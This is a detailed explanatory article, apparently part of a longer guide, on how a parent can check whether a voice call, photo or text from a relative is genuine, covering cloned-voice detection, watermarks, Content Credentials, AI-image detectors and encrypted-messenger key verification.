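Listeners did somewhat better on longer clips and on spontaneous speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57 per cent for scripted clips and 77 per cent for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions, which is not possible with a five-second voice note.

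In a preregistered experiment, listeners classified voices as human or AI-generated significantly better than chance (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*). But the skill may be hard to teach quickly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech without making their answers more accurate.

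### Recognising a familiar voice

Parents usually notice that a voice sounds like their child without asking themselves whether it is synthetic. Barrington and colleagues tested this kind of judgement by playing pairs of clips to another 304 listeners and asking whether the same person was speaking in both, without telling them that some of the voices were artificial. The typical (median) listener answered "same person" for 100 per cent of the pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83 per cent of those with a real clip and a clone, and 11 per cent of those with different people who had similar voices.

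For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected about 125,000 such judgements from 1,290 listeners, using recordings of 100 public figures that lasted about 12 seconds on average. Listeners said they heard the same person 69 per cent of the time for two real recordings of one speaker, 59 per cent for a recording and a clone, and 26 per cent for two different speakers. The real recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, which probably explains why listeners matched them less reliably than in the earlier study. A match is fair evidence against an impostor who uses his own voice, but very weak evidence against a clone, because listeners were only about 1.2 times as likely to report a match for a genuine recording as for a cloned one.

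Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. In nearly four-fifths of Tang and Groh's judgements, the listener failed to name the person in the first recording. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better, and some evidence suggests that this helps. In a pilot study, *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), listeners responded faster to familiar speakers and gave them lower similarity scores than they gave strangers, perhaps because they noticed finer differences. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026), 65 followers of two social media creators listened to a virtual character that spoke with a clone of the creator's voice. Many recognised the voice but pointed out where it differed from the original. However, they were calmly evaluating an animated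 character, not responding to a request for help.

Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2025), in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, came closer to a real attack. They recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from what appeared to be a trusted number. The researchers found that the cloned voice and trusted number together were highly persuasive in getting people to comply. Participants thought the scam would work especially well in a family emergency, such as an arrest or a car accident, and saw no immediate defence except an agreed code word.

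The study shows that such a call can deceive people who know the voice well, but seven pairs are too few to establish how often. It also cannot show how much of the effect came from the voice, because the call also displayed the trusted number, which criminals can fake.

Victims' accounts are consistent with this. For *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people about deepfake scams and found that they had relied on familiar voices and the social context instead of verifying who was speaking. Jennifer DeStefano had the same experience when she believed she was hearing her kidnapped daughter. A frightened parent is unlikely to listen as critically as an experiment volunteer whose only task is to judge voices.

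### What a speech detector measures

Software can pick up differences that people do not hear. A typical detector cuts a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and calculates numbers that summarise how each slice's energy is divided between low and high frequencies. These numbers form a grid, with time along one edge and frequency along the other. A neural network trained on many labelled examples then looks for small irregularities that speech generators leave in such grids.

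The system in *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turns half a second of speech into a 60-by-16 grid of 960 numbers, and two seconds into 3,780 numbers. Neighbouring numbers resemble each other, so they are equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones, as are the tokens of a sentence. Even so, there are far more of these numbers than tokens in a short text.

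A phone line can destroy some of this evidence. Phones save data by compressing speech with a codec, a program that discards detail listeners will hardly miss. That detail may include traces of a speech generator. Networks also lose packets, the small pieces in which they send the sound, which leaves gaps. Compression and packet loss can also make genuine speech look irregular.

Shi and colleagues designed their detector, S-MGAA, for short and damaged recordings. They trained it on about 1.8 million real and fake recordings that included 30 types of degradation. They tested it on clean audio and on audio with five levels of damage from codecs and packet loss. They also trained and tested nine other detectors, including the older and widely used AASIST, on the same data.

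They measure accuracy by the equal error rate. Any detector can be set to catch more fakes, but it will then raise more false alarms. The equal error rate is the detector's error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it flags as fake. The figures below are for the best version of S-MGAA.

| Length of speech | S-MGAA, clean audio | S-MGAA, heaviest damage | S-MGAA, average | AASIST, average |
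|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2.70% | 4.95% | 3.44% | 5.88% |
| 1 second | 1.25% | 2.46% | 1.50% | 4.73% |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.53% | 1.35% | 0.75% | 2.10% |
| 2 seconds | 0.24% | 0.78% | 0.36% | 0.99% |

On a benchmark like this, two seconds of speech can be enough, even over a bad line. S-MGAA's average error at two seconds implies a likelihood ratio of about 277, compared with about 2 for the Binoculars text detector on 10 tokens. Even half a second, roughly the length of "Hi, Mum", gives a ratio of 28.

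The program is also small and fast. It needed about a fifth of a second on a desktop computer to examine half a second of speech. Barrington and colleagues point out that most forensic tools work on a recording after the event, and a tool that listens to calls as they happen would raise serious privacy concerns. A detector small enough to run on the recipient's phone could ease those concerns, because the audio would not have to leave the phone.

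### False alarms when fake calls are rare

Even a detector with a low error rate can give mostly false warnings if it screens every call. Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 uses a fake voice, and that a detector analyses the first half-second of each call with an error rate of 3.44 per cent. In 100,000 calls, it would flag about 97 of the 100 fake ones and about 3,437 of the 99,900 genuine ones, so fewer than 3 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

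Warnings are much more reliable if the detector waits for two seconds of speech. Its error rate is then 0.36 per cent, so it flags about 100 fake calls and 360 genuine ones, and about 22 per cent of its warnings are correct. A user could also choose a stricter setting, which would raise fewer false alarms but miss more fakes. Or the phone could test only suspicious calls, such as those from unknown numbers that ask for money. If half of those calls used a fake voice, a flag after half a second would be right about 97 per cent of the time.

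A synthetic voice is also stronger evidence of fraud than a machine-written text, because honest people rarely use one for personal calls. Exceptions include people who have lost their speech and use a copy of their old voice.

Suppose a fifth of fraudulent callers use a cloned voice and no honest callers do. The half-second detector would then flag about 22 per cent of fraudulent calls (most of those with clones, and a few of the others by mistake) and 3.44 per cent of honest ones. A fraudulent call would therefore be about 6.4 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. With the two-second detector, this likelihood ratio rises to about 56. In the earlier example about text, no detector could raise the ratio above 2.

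A pass is much less useful than a warning. Under the same assumptions, four-fifths of fraudulent callers speak in a human voice, and even a perfect detector would pass them all. A pass would therefore lower the odds of fraud by at most a fifth.

### Recordings unlike the training data

Shi and colleagues focused their test on short clips and poor connections. They did not report separate results for speech generators missing from the training data, though a criminal may well use one. Detectors often do much worse on unfamiliar material, partly because they learn accidental features of the recordings they train on.

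Silence is an example of such a feature. ASVspoof 2019, a benchmark that many researchers use to train and compare detectors, contains both real and synthetic speech. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured the silence before the first word in the benchmark's test recordings. The median was 0.77 seconds for the genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for the fakes. They then built a classifier that used only the lengths of the silences at the beginning and end of a recording, and it had an equal error rate of 18.82 per cent. A detector can thus score well above chance on this benchmark without learning anything about synthetic speech.

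The researchers also tested the same classifier on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures from publicly available sources. There, the fakes had the longer opening silences, and the classifier did no better than guessing, with an error rate of 49 per cent.

Elabid and Arar then tested a detector that runs a small classifier on the output of WavLM, Microsoft's general speech model. They trained the classifier only on ASVspoof and ran every test both with the original recordings and with the silence at each end trimmed off. The table gives the equal error rates for one version of the detector on clips of up to four seconds.

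| Training audio | Test audio | Error on ASVspoof | Error on In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Original | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | Original | 5.37% | 16.93% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

Trimming silence from only the test recordings multiplied the error on ASVspoof, the familiar benchmark, by five, so the detector had depended heavily on silence. Silence was only part of the problem, because when it was trimmed from both the training and test recordings, the error on In-the-Wild was still two and a half times the error on ASVspoof. In-the-Wild differs from the training data in its speakers, recording conditions and fakes, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

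An error rate of 18.26 per cent would make the detector useless for screening ordinary calls. If 1 call in 1,000 were fake, it would flag more than 220 genuine calls for each fake it caught. The detector would still be of some use on a call that already had an even chance of being fake, because a flag would then be right about 82 per cent of the time.

The 18 per cent error rate outside the laboratory may not apply to every detector. Elabid and Arar deliberately left the speech model, WavLM, unchanged because they wanted to understand it rather than build the most accurate detector. Stronger systems usually adjust the speech model during training. The collection also has only 54 speakers of each kind, so the error rates on it are uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction.

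Even so, the comparison is a reason to be cautious about error rates below 1 per cent. Shi and colleagues trained partly on a later ASVspoof collection and did not test S-MGAA with silence removed. Criminals also adopt new software. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* describes reliable detection as largely unresolved because developers keep producing new cloning methods.

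### Voiceprints

A voiceprint check compares the caller with an earlier recording of the person they claim to be. Some banks use one to identify customers by phone. The software turns each recording into a list of a few hundred numbers, called an embedding, and treats the two lists as arrows in a space with that many dimensions. If the lists are a and b, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

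c = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. A score near 1 means the voices are very similar, and the bank accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold.

This works against an impostor with a different voice, but a clone is made to sound similar. Tang and Groh argue that a bank's system would probably accept clones of a customer, including some that people would hear as somebody else. They did not test any bank's system, but their results with publicly available speaker models support this. They labelled each clone as the same speaker as its source, and four of the models had equal error rates below 2 per cent against those labels, which suggests that those models accepted most of the clones. At the same high similarity score, listeners were also less likely to hear the same person in a synthetic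 recording than in a real one.

*Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports that cloned voices substantially degrade automatic speaker identification, and recommends checking whether a recording is cloned before comparing the speakers. A voiceprint check therefore needs a synthetic-speech detector to screen the recording first, and the combined test is less reliable when the speech comes from a generator unfamiliar to the detector.

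### Audio watermarks

Makers of speech generators can also watermark the sound with a pattern that people can't hear. Some recent methods build the pattern into the vocoder, the part of the generator that produces the final sound wave. Predictable wording is less of a problem than it is for a text watermark, because even "Hi, Mum" contains thousands of sound samples that the generator can alter slightly. But the pattern has to survive the phone's codec, which removes detail that people can't hear.

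Audio watermarks otherwise share the weaknesses of text watermarks. Barrington and colleagues point out that scammers can switch to a generator that does not add a watermark.

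## Testing a single image

A parent who doubts "Mum, new number, can you pay this today?" may ask for proof, and the sender may reply with a photograph of a smashed phone, a hospital wristband or the daughter herself. A photograph contains far more data than an eight-word message. Even a small 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, which leaves plenty of room for a watermark and gives a detector much more to analyse.

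Images present different difficulties. Many image generators add no watermark. Messaging apps shrink and compress photos, and a screenshot loses any record attached to the original file. A genuine photograph with a false story contains nothing artificial for software to find.

It makes sense to start with the checks that give the fewest false alarms:

| Check | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
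|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed record | Which device or program made the file, and any edits on record | Very little, as most files never had a record or have lost it |
| 2. Watermark | A participating AI tool made or edited the picture | Very little, as many AI tools add no mark that the checker can read |
| 3. Earlier copies online | The picture is older than the story, or somebody has altered it | The search engine has no copy |
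| 4. AI-image detector | AI was probably involved, if the detector has a low false-positive rate | Little, as good detectors still miss many fakes |

Of the four checks, only the search for earlier copies can show that a criminal has reused a genuine photograph, so it is worth doing even if the other three find nothing. None of the checks identifies the sender.

### Judging by eye

Commonwealth Bank in Australia surveyed 1,988 people in September 2025. According to the bank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026), 89 per cent were at least somewhat confident they could spot an AI-generated scam, but they told real images from AI-generated ones only 42 per cent of the time.

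The bank describes this as worse than guessing, but its announcement doesn't include the number of images or the answers people could choose from. If the bank counted "unsure" answers as mistakes, as Bhatti and colleagues did with voices, the comparison with guessing is wrong. The sample images in the announcement come from a 2022 study by Nightingale and Farid. If the survey used images from the same study, the result measures how well people spot fakes that are several years old, and newer ones are probably harder to spot.

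*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people on large 4K screens with no time limit. Accuracy fell when the images had passed through social platforms or when somebody had printed, scanned or re-photographed them. It improved significantly after the participants studied a few examples. A worried parent who looks at a compressed copy on a phone has a much smaller screen and hasn't studied any examples.

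### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are signed records of how a media file was made and edited. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and use the same kind of digital signature as a signed message. For a photograph, the process is:

1. The camera reduces the image data to a hash.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list of statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time and any use of AI. The manifest includes the hash, which ties it to this particular picture.
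3. It signs the manifest with a secret key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside company, known as a certificate authority, confirms whose key this is. C2PA keeps a Trust List of the authorities it has approved.
5. If somebody edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed manifest with a new hash, a description of the edit and a link to the earlier manifest.
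6. The recipient's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and certificates, and displays the history.

If somebody edits the picture in a program that ignores the standard but leaves the record in place, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

The protection does not cover the whole file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, points out that the hash skips an "exclusion range", where anyone can change the data without breaking the signature. It argues that the check should also protect the other metadata in the file. Many photos, for example, have unsigned Exif data, which can include the date and place, and anyone can edit it. A recipient should rely only on the details inside the signed record.

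### What a valid record shows

A certificate links a key to a camera, a phone or a program. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that a valid record "is not proof that the content is true", because the reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

Suppose the sender of the text to "Mum" sends a picture of a cracked phone, and a valid record shows that a Google Pixel took it. The parent then knows what kind of device took the picture and that any later change would have left a trace, but not who was holding the Pixel or whose phone is cracked. A criminal can buy a Pixel and photograph any broken phone. He can also photograph a screen that shows an AI-generated picture, and the record will correctly show that a camera took the photograph. If he has stolen the daughter's phone, it will sign his pictures just as it signs hers.

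A valid record is more useful when it contradicts the sender. A picture of this morning's car accident cannot be genuine if its record lists an AI image generator or a date from last year.

### Which devices and platforms use the record

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and Adobe has built them into its Creative Cloud programs. The built-in camera app on Google's Pixel 10 adds them to every photo, 9to5Google reports, and Google is extending them to video on the Pixel 8 and later models. OpenAI has added Content Credentials to its generated images since 2024.

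The record often does not reach the recipient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) adds resizing and file format changes. A messaging app that resizes or recompresses a photo is therefore likely to remove the record, even if both people have phones that support it.

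Some apps can also send a picture without the usual processing. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of how to trace generated images to their source, mentions separate "File" and "Original" modes in WeChat, which the researchers avoided because they wanted the app's default processing. A recipient who wants to check the record can ask for the original as a file. The record is then more likely to survive, but a genuine sender's phone may never have added one.

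Social platforms can read the record and label AI-generated pictures, but they do so inconsistently. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested this in October 2025 with 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (about 33 per cent). Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

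Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

The result depended partly on which tool made the picture. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that it did not seem to add Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai site. Meta marks these pictures with a different metadata field. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of them, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

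These audits covered public posts, and the results may differ for private messages. But if platforms that have promised to label AI content miss a third or more of it, a recipient can infer nothing from a missing label.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera with a software update on 27 August 2025. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. The camera could combine several raw images, including one from a camera without Content Credentials, and sign the result as if it were an ordinary photograph it had taken. A user could therefore get a valid signature for a picture that the camera should have refused to sign.

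Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate issued for it. The company told customers in an email, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), that the credentials on pictures already taken were no longer valid.

The pictures still passed online checks. The tools did not check whether a camera's certificate had been revoked, because the standard procedure did not require it, according to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Cameras that already had the update but had not since connected to Nikon's online service also kept signing pictures.

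C2PA made revocation checks optional for the recipient's software. A trusted time-stamp shows when the camera signed a picture, and the signing software can look up the certificate's status at that moment, so an old photograph remains valid after its certificate expires. This works if a thief steals a key in June and every signature from before June is sound. Nikon's service had the flaw from its first day, so an early date did not make a signature safer.

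### Image watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot that removes the signed record. The most widely used image watermark is Google's SynthID, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe in *SynthID-Image*. After a generator produces a picture, a neural network changes the pixels by amounts too small for people to see. A second network scores any picture on how likely it is to contain such changes.

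A version for partner companies can hide 136 bits of information in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The picture has 786,432 colour values, or about 5,800 for each bit, so the pattern can survive the loss of much of the detail, while an eight-word text has no comparable spare data.

The software still has to decide how high a score counts as a watermark. Gowal and colleagues compare the picture's score with those of n pictures that are known to have no watermark. If k of them score at least as high, the result is

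p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 comparison pictures score at least as high as the one being tested, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05 per cent. A checker that reports a watermark only when p is 0.1 per cent or less will wrongly flag at most about 1 in 1,000 unmarked pictures, as long as those pictures resemble the comparison set.

Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration, including compression, noise and geometric changes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the checker found 99.98 per cent of the watermarks when the strength of the alterations varied at random, and 99.72 per cent when every alteration was at its most severe. Under the most severe geometric changes, the detection rate was 99.97 per cent for SynthID and about 15 per cent for StegaStamp, an older method.

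This test used simulated changes on Google's own system, but everyday use has produced failures. In an overview of detection tools, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that SynthID's checker missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also notes that internet users have created tools said to remove the watermark.

#### Who can read the watermark

In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone who signs in (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Users can upload a picture and see whether it has the mark. The site recognises media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, according to Rijo (2026), *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says Apple will join them soon.

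Google's Gemini chatbot can also check for SynthID, but its help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, says that it recognises only content from Google's own tools. In mid-2026, a fact-checker found that if a user checked two files in the same conversation, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second (Schenk, 2026, *Warning*). Google told him on 16 July that it had fixed the fault.

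OpenAI's checker looks for SynthID and Content Credentials in files that OpenAI's tools have processed. Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has a separate checker for its products. EBU reports that Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's checker failed to identify some of Meta's own images after cropping.

New laws in California and the EU require many AI companies to offer such a checker to the public. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 companies whose products generate images, video or audio. Seven of them seemed to have no public checker. When the investigators tested the other checkers on images from each company's own tool, only one recognised every image.

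#### What the result means

A detected watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool made or edited the picture. As with text, it is much weaker evidence of fraud, since the same mark may appear on a photo that a daughter brightened with AI.

If the SynthID website finds no mark, the parent has learned very little. The picture may come from a generator that does not use SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. Suppose that a picture has an even chance of being AI-generated, and that 40 per cent of AI-generated pictures have a readable SynthID mark. Finding no mark lowers the odds that the picture is AI-generated from 1:1 to 0.6:1, which is still a 38 per cent chance. Criminals can choose a generator without a watermark, so the result probably means even less for pictures used in scams. OpenAI's checker gives no verdict when it finds no signal.

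### Earlier copies online

A reverse image search, such as Google Lens or TinEye, looks for other copies of a picture on the web. The search engine turns each picture into a compact numerical description and looks for similar descriptions in its database. Gowal and colleagues, who considered this method for tracing AI images, note that false matches become more common as the database grows. The user therefore has to check whether the matches really are the same picture.

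An earlier copy of a photograph can show that the sender's story is false. If the picture of the smashed phone appeared in a repair shop's advertisement two years ago, the sender's story is untrue, but tests for AI would correctly find nothing wrong because the photograph is genuine. The original version of a picture can also show what somebody has changed.

Failing to find a copy means much less, because search engines cover only part of the web and don't index private accounts or chats. A picture that a criminal copied from the daughter's private Instagram account will pass this check. The parent may do better by looking for the picture in the daughter's own posts and old family messages.

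### AI-image detectors

An AI-image detector looks for unintended signs that an image was generated. Some detectors look for traces that generators leave in the fine detail of a picture. Others are large neural networks that first learned to describe images in general and were then trained to separate real images from fake ones. Users can also ask a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, such as Gemini, whether an image is AI-generated.

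Compression, resizing and cropping can destroy the fine traces. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) notes that detectors of this kind also often perform poorly on images from new generators. To measure the effect of sharing, Li and colleagues sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images through services including WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat and Facebook, two to six times each. They also made copies by printing and scanning the images, or photographing them on paper, on a screen or from a projector. Then they tested 17 detectors. The table shows the share of AI-generated images that each of four detectors caught.

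| Detector | Original files | After two to six transfers | After scanning or re-photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% |
| DNF | 90.6% | 91.0% | 0.05% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

These four coped well with messaging apps, but 14 of the 17 detectors caught fewer fakes after the transfers. The share caught fell by 72 percentage points for Freq-Net, 80 for Fusing and 97 for SAFE. Scanning and re-photographing made 16 of the 17 perform worse. DNF then classed almost every picture as real, so a criminal could have defeated it by photographing a fake on his screen. AIDE was the steadiest, but it wrongly flagged about 21 per cent of genuine original photographs as fake.

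The detectors had an advantage in this test because Li and colleagues had first trained them further on part of the same collection. A detector has no such training on the pictures that criminals send.

In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to those conditions. They collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They kept screenshots and compressed copies as they found them, but cropped out surrounding captions and logos. The table shows eight of the 24 detectors they tested, with a likelihood ratio calculated from each pair of percentages.

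| Detector | Type | AI images flagged | Genuine photographs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General AI model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General AI model | 40.5% | 1.7% | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | General AI model | 57.3% | 3.1% | 18 |
| PE-518 | Image detector | 22.8% | 1.7% | 13 |
| B-Free | Image detector | 36.3% | 3.1% | 12 |
| UniGenDet | Specialist language model | 45.0% | 9.6% | 4.7 |
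| FakeVLM | Specialist language model | 66.5% | 49.5% | 1.3 |
| PGC | Image detector | 15.5% | 14.6% | 1.1 |

FakeVLM caught the largest share of fakes, but it also flagged almost half of the genuine photographs, so its warnings are almost useless. A warning from Gemini is good evidence. If a picture has an even chance of being fake, a warning from Gemini raises that chance to about 97 per cent, while the absence of a warning lowers it only to about 29 per cent. If only 1 picture in 100 is fake, a warning raises the chance from 1 per cent to about 28 per cent.

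PE-518's average score, with real and fake images weighted equally, was 95 per cent on eight other image collections but only 61 per cent on this one. Combining detectors would not have solved the problem, because many of them failed on the same pictures. For 37 per cent of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the 24 detectors classified the image as real.

Even Gemini may do worse on a private message than these results suggest. The general AI models sometimes identified a fake from facts about the event. Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. The models also used captions and visible logos. On the 126 images that Yu and colleagues had cropped from posts, Gemini caught 78 per cent when given the whole post and 60 per cent when given only the picture. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 62 to 34 per cent. A photograph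 of a daughter in a hospital bed usually has no logo, and there are no news reports that would show whether she is in hospital.

Small edits were the hardest to detect. A criminal who has a real photograph of the daughter can add a bandage or change the room behind her, leaving her face untouched, instead of generating a new picture. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited pictures. In 17 of these pairs, most of the detectors accepted both versions as real. One edited picture, submitted as proof that somebody had cleared a fire hazard outside a shop, was a real photograph from which AI had removed two parked vehicles. None of the 24 detectors both flagged it and accepted the original.

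## Signed messages and contact keys

Detectors become less reliable as messages get shorter, but digital signatures don't. The software signs only a message's hash, so the signature for "yes" is the same size as the signature for a novel (64 bytes in the widely used Ed25519 method). Forging either signature without the secret key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cameras use signatures for Content Credentials, and mail servers use them to show which domain sent an email.

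An extra risk with very short messages is that a criminal could copy a signed "yes" and send it later as the answer to a different question, and the signature would still be valid. The software therefore has to sign the words together with details such as the recipient, the time and the message's place in the conversation.

### Why ordinary texts carry no signature

An SMS holds 140 bytes. A 64-byte signature would leave 76 bytes, enough for 86 ordinary letters instead of 160. If the message includes an emoji or a Chinese character, the phone switches to two bytes per character, and the signature would reduce the limit from 70 characters to 38. "Mum, new number, can you pay this today?" takes up 35 bytes, so it would fit, but the signature would be almost twice as long as the message.

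Message length is the smaller obstacle, since a phone can split a long text across several SMS messages. Both phones would also need software that can process the signature, and the mother would need a trustworthy copy of her daughter's public key. SMS provides neither, but apps with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, already have the software and a directory of public keys.

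### How Signal and WhatsApp authenticate a message

Signal and WhatsApp, which uses Signal's protocol, attach an authentication code to each private message rather than signing it. The two phones agree on a secret that nobody else knows and use it to create the codes.

They agree on the secret with a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Both phones know a large prime number p and a smaller number g. The daughter's phone picks a secret number a and publishes A = gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The mother's phone picks b and publishes B = gᵇ mod p. Each phone then raises the other's public number to the power of its own secret:

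K = Bᵃ mod p = Aᵇ mod p

With the toy values p = 23, g = 5, a = 4 and b = 3, the public numbers are A = 4 and B = 10, and both phones compute K = 18. With realistically large numbers, an eavesdropper who knows A and B cannot feasibly work out K. Signal does an equivalent calculation on an elliptic curve and combines several results, some of which depend on each person's long-term identity key.

From this shared secret, the phones derive a fresh key k for each message. The sender's phone calculates

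tag = MAC(k, message)

where MAC, short for message authentication code, is a hash that also depends on the key. The recipient's phone repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. A copied "yes" fails because its key has already been used up.

The mother knows she didn't write the message, so if the tag is correct, she can conclude that it came from a device with her daughter's key. She can't prove this to anyone else, because her own phone also has k and could have produced the same tag. A digital signature would let anyone with the public key confirm who signed.

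The designers wanted this deniability. *When Signal Hits the Fan* (Schröder, Huber and colleagues, 2016) describes Signal as combining encrypted email, which works when the recipient is offline, with the security properties of Off-the-Record Messaging (OTR), an older protocol meant to make online chats as deniable as a private conversation. A parent loses nothing from deniability, since she only needs to convince herself of who sent the message. Deniability also doesn't stop anyone from taking a screenshot, or a court from relying on other evidence.

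### Comparing keys with a contact

The mother's app gets her daughter's public key from the company's server. Anyone who controlled that server could supply their own key instead, read her messages, change them and pass them on. In *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, Signal engineer Yen (2026) calls this a very advanced and unlikely attack that would require either an outsider who could get past a major cloud provider's security or an insider with special access.

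Two people can rule out such a swap by comparing a 60-digit number, which Signal calls a safety number and WhatsApp a security code. Thirty digits come from each person's identity key. If both phones show the same 60 digits, they are using the same pair of keys. Scanning a QR code makes the comparison automatically.

To verify a contact:

1. Do it before any emergency, and in person if possible.
2. Open the check. In Signal, open the contact's profile and choose "View Safety Number". In WhatsApp, open the contact's info and find the security code. In Google Messages, tap the contact's name and then "Verify keys". In Apple's iMessage, both people first turn on Contact Key Verification in their settings, then open the conversation's details and choose "Verify Contact" at the same time.
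3. Scan the QR code on the other person's phone. In Google Messages, each person must scan the other's. In iMessage, compare the short code on the two screens.
4. If you are apart, compare the codes on a call to a number you already had, and not in the chat you are checking.
5. If they match, mark the contact as verified where the app allows it. If they don't, stop using the chat until you have found out why.

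| App, late 2026 | Manual check | Automatic check | When a contact's key changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 60 digits or QR code | Yes, if the app has the contact's phone number | Notice in the chat |
| WhatsApp | 60 digits or QR code | Yes, on the security code page | Notice only if the user has turned notices on |
| iMessage | Short code, or a public code saved in the contact card | Yes, with alerts if both people have turned the feature on | Alert in the chat if the new key fails the check |
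| Google Messages | QR codes, scanned both ways | None in Google's instructions | Status changes to "Keys no longer verified" |

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Upgrading WhatsApp security* points out that WhatsApp will not tell users about a contact's new key unless they change the default setting.

Google's key verification also isn't available if the contact's phone has a different operating system, according to Google's *Android System Key Verifier*. *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today* (Weber, 2026) reports that encrypted chats between iPhones and Android phones began rolling out in beta on 11 May 2026. But a mother with an Android phone and a daughter with an iPhone would still need another app, such as Signal, to compare keys.

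Apple can use a shorter code because the phones create it with a short authentication string (SAS) protocol, in which each phone commits to a random value before it learns the other's. With an ordinary key fingerprint, an attacker can generate millions of keys in advance and pick one whose digits look right. The SAS protocol limits him to one guess per attempt, with a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of success for a code of k bits. It also requires both people to open the screen at the same time.

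### Key transparency

Comparing codes by hand soon becomes impractical. A new phone usually means a new key and a new comparison, and a group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs (Meta, 2023). Key transparency replaces most of this work with a public log of keys.

The company records every new key in a log that it can only add to. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. If anyone alters an old entry, the root changes.

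Several parties then check the log:

- Outside auditors confirm that each new version only adds entries, and sign its root. They never sign two different versions of the same update.
- The daughter's phone looks up her own entries and warns her if it finds a key that isn't hers.
- The mother's phone confirms that the key it received for her daughter is the one in the log.

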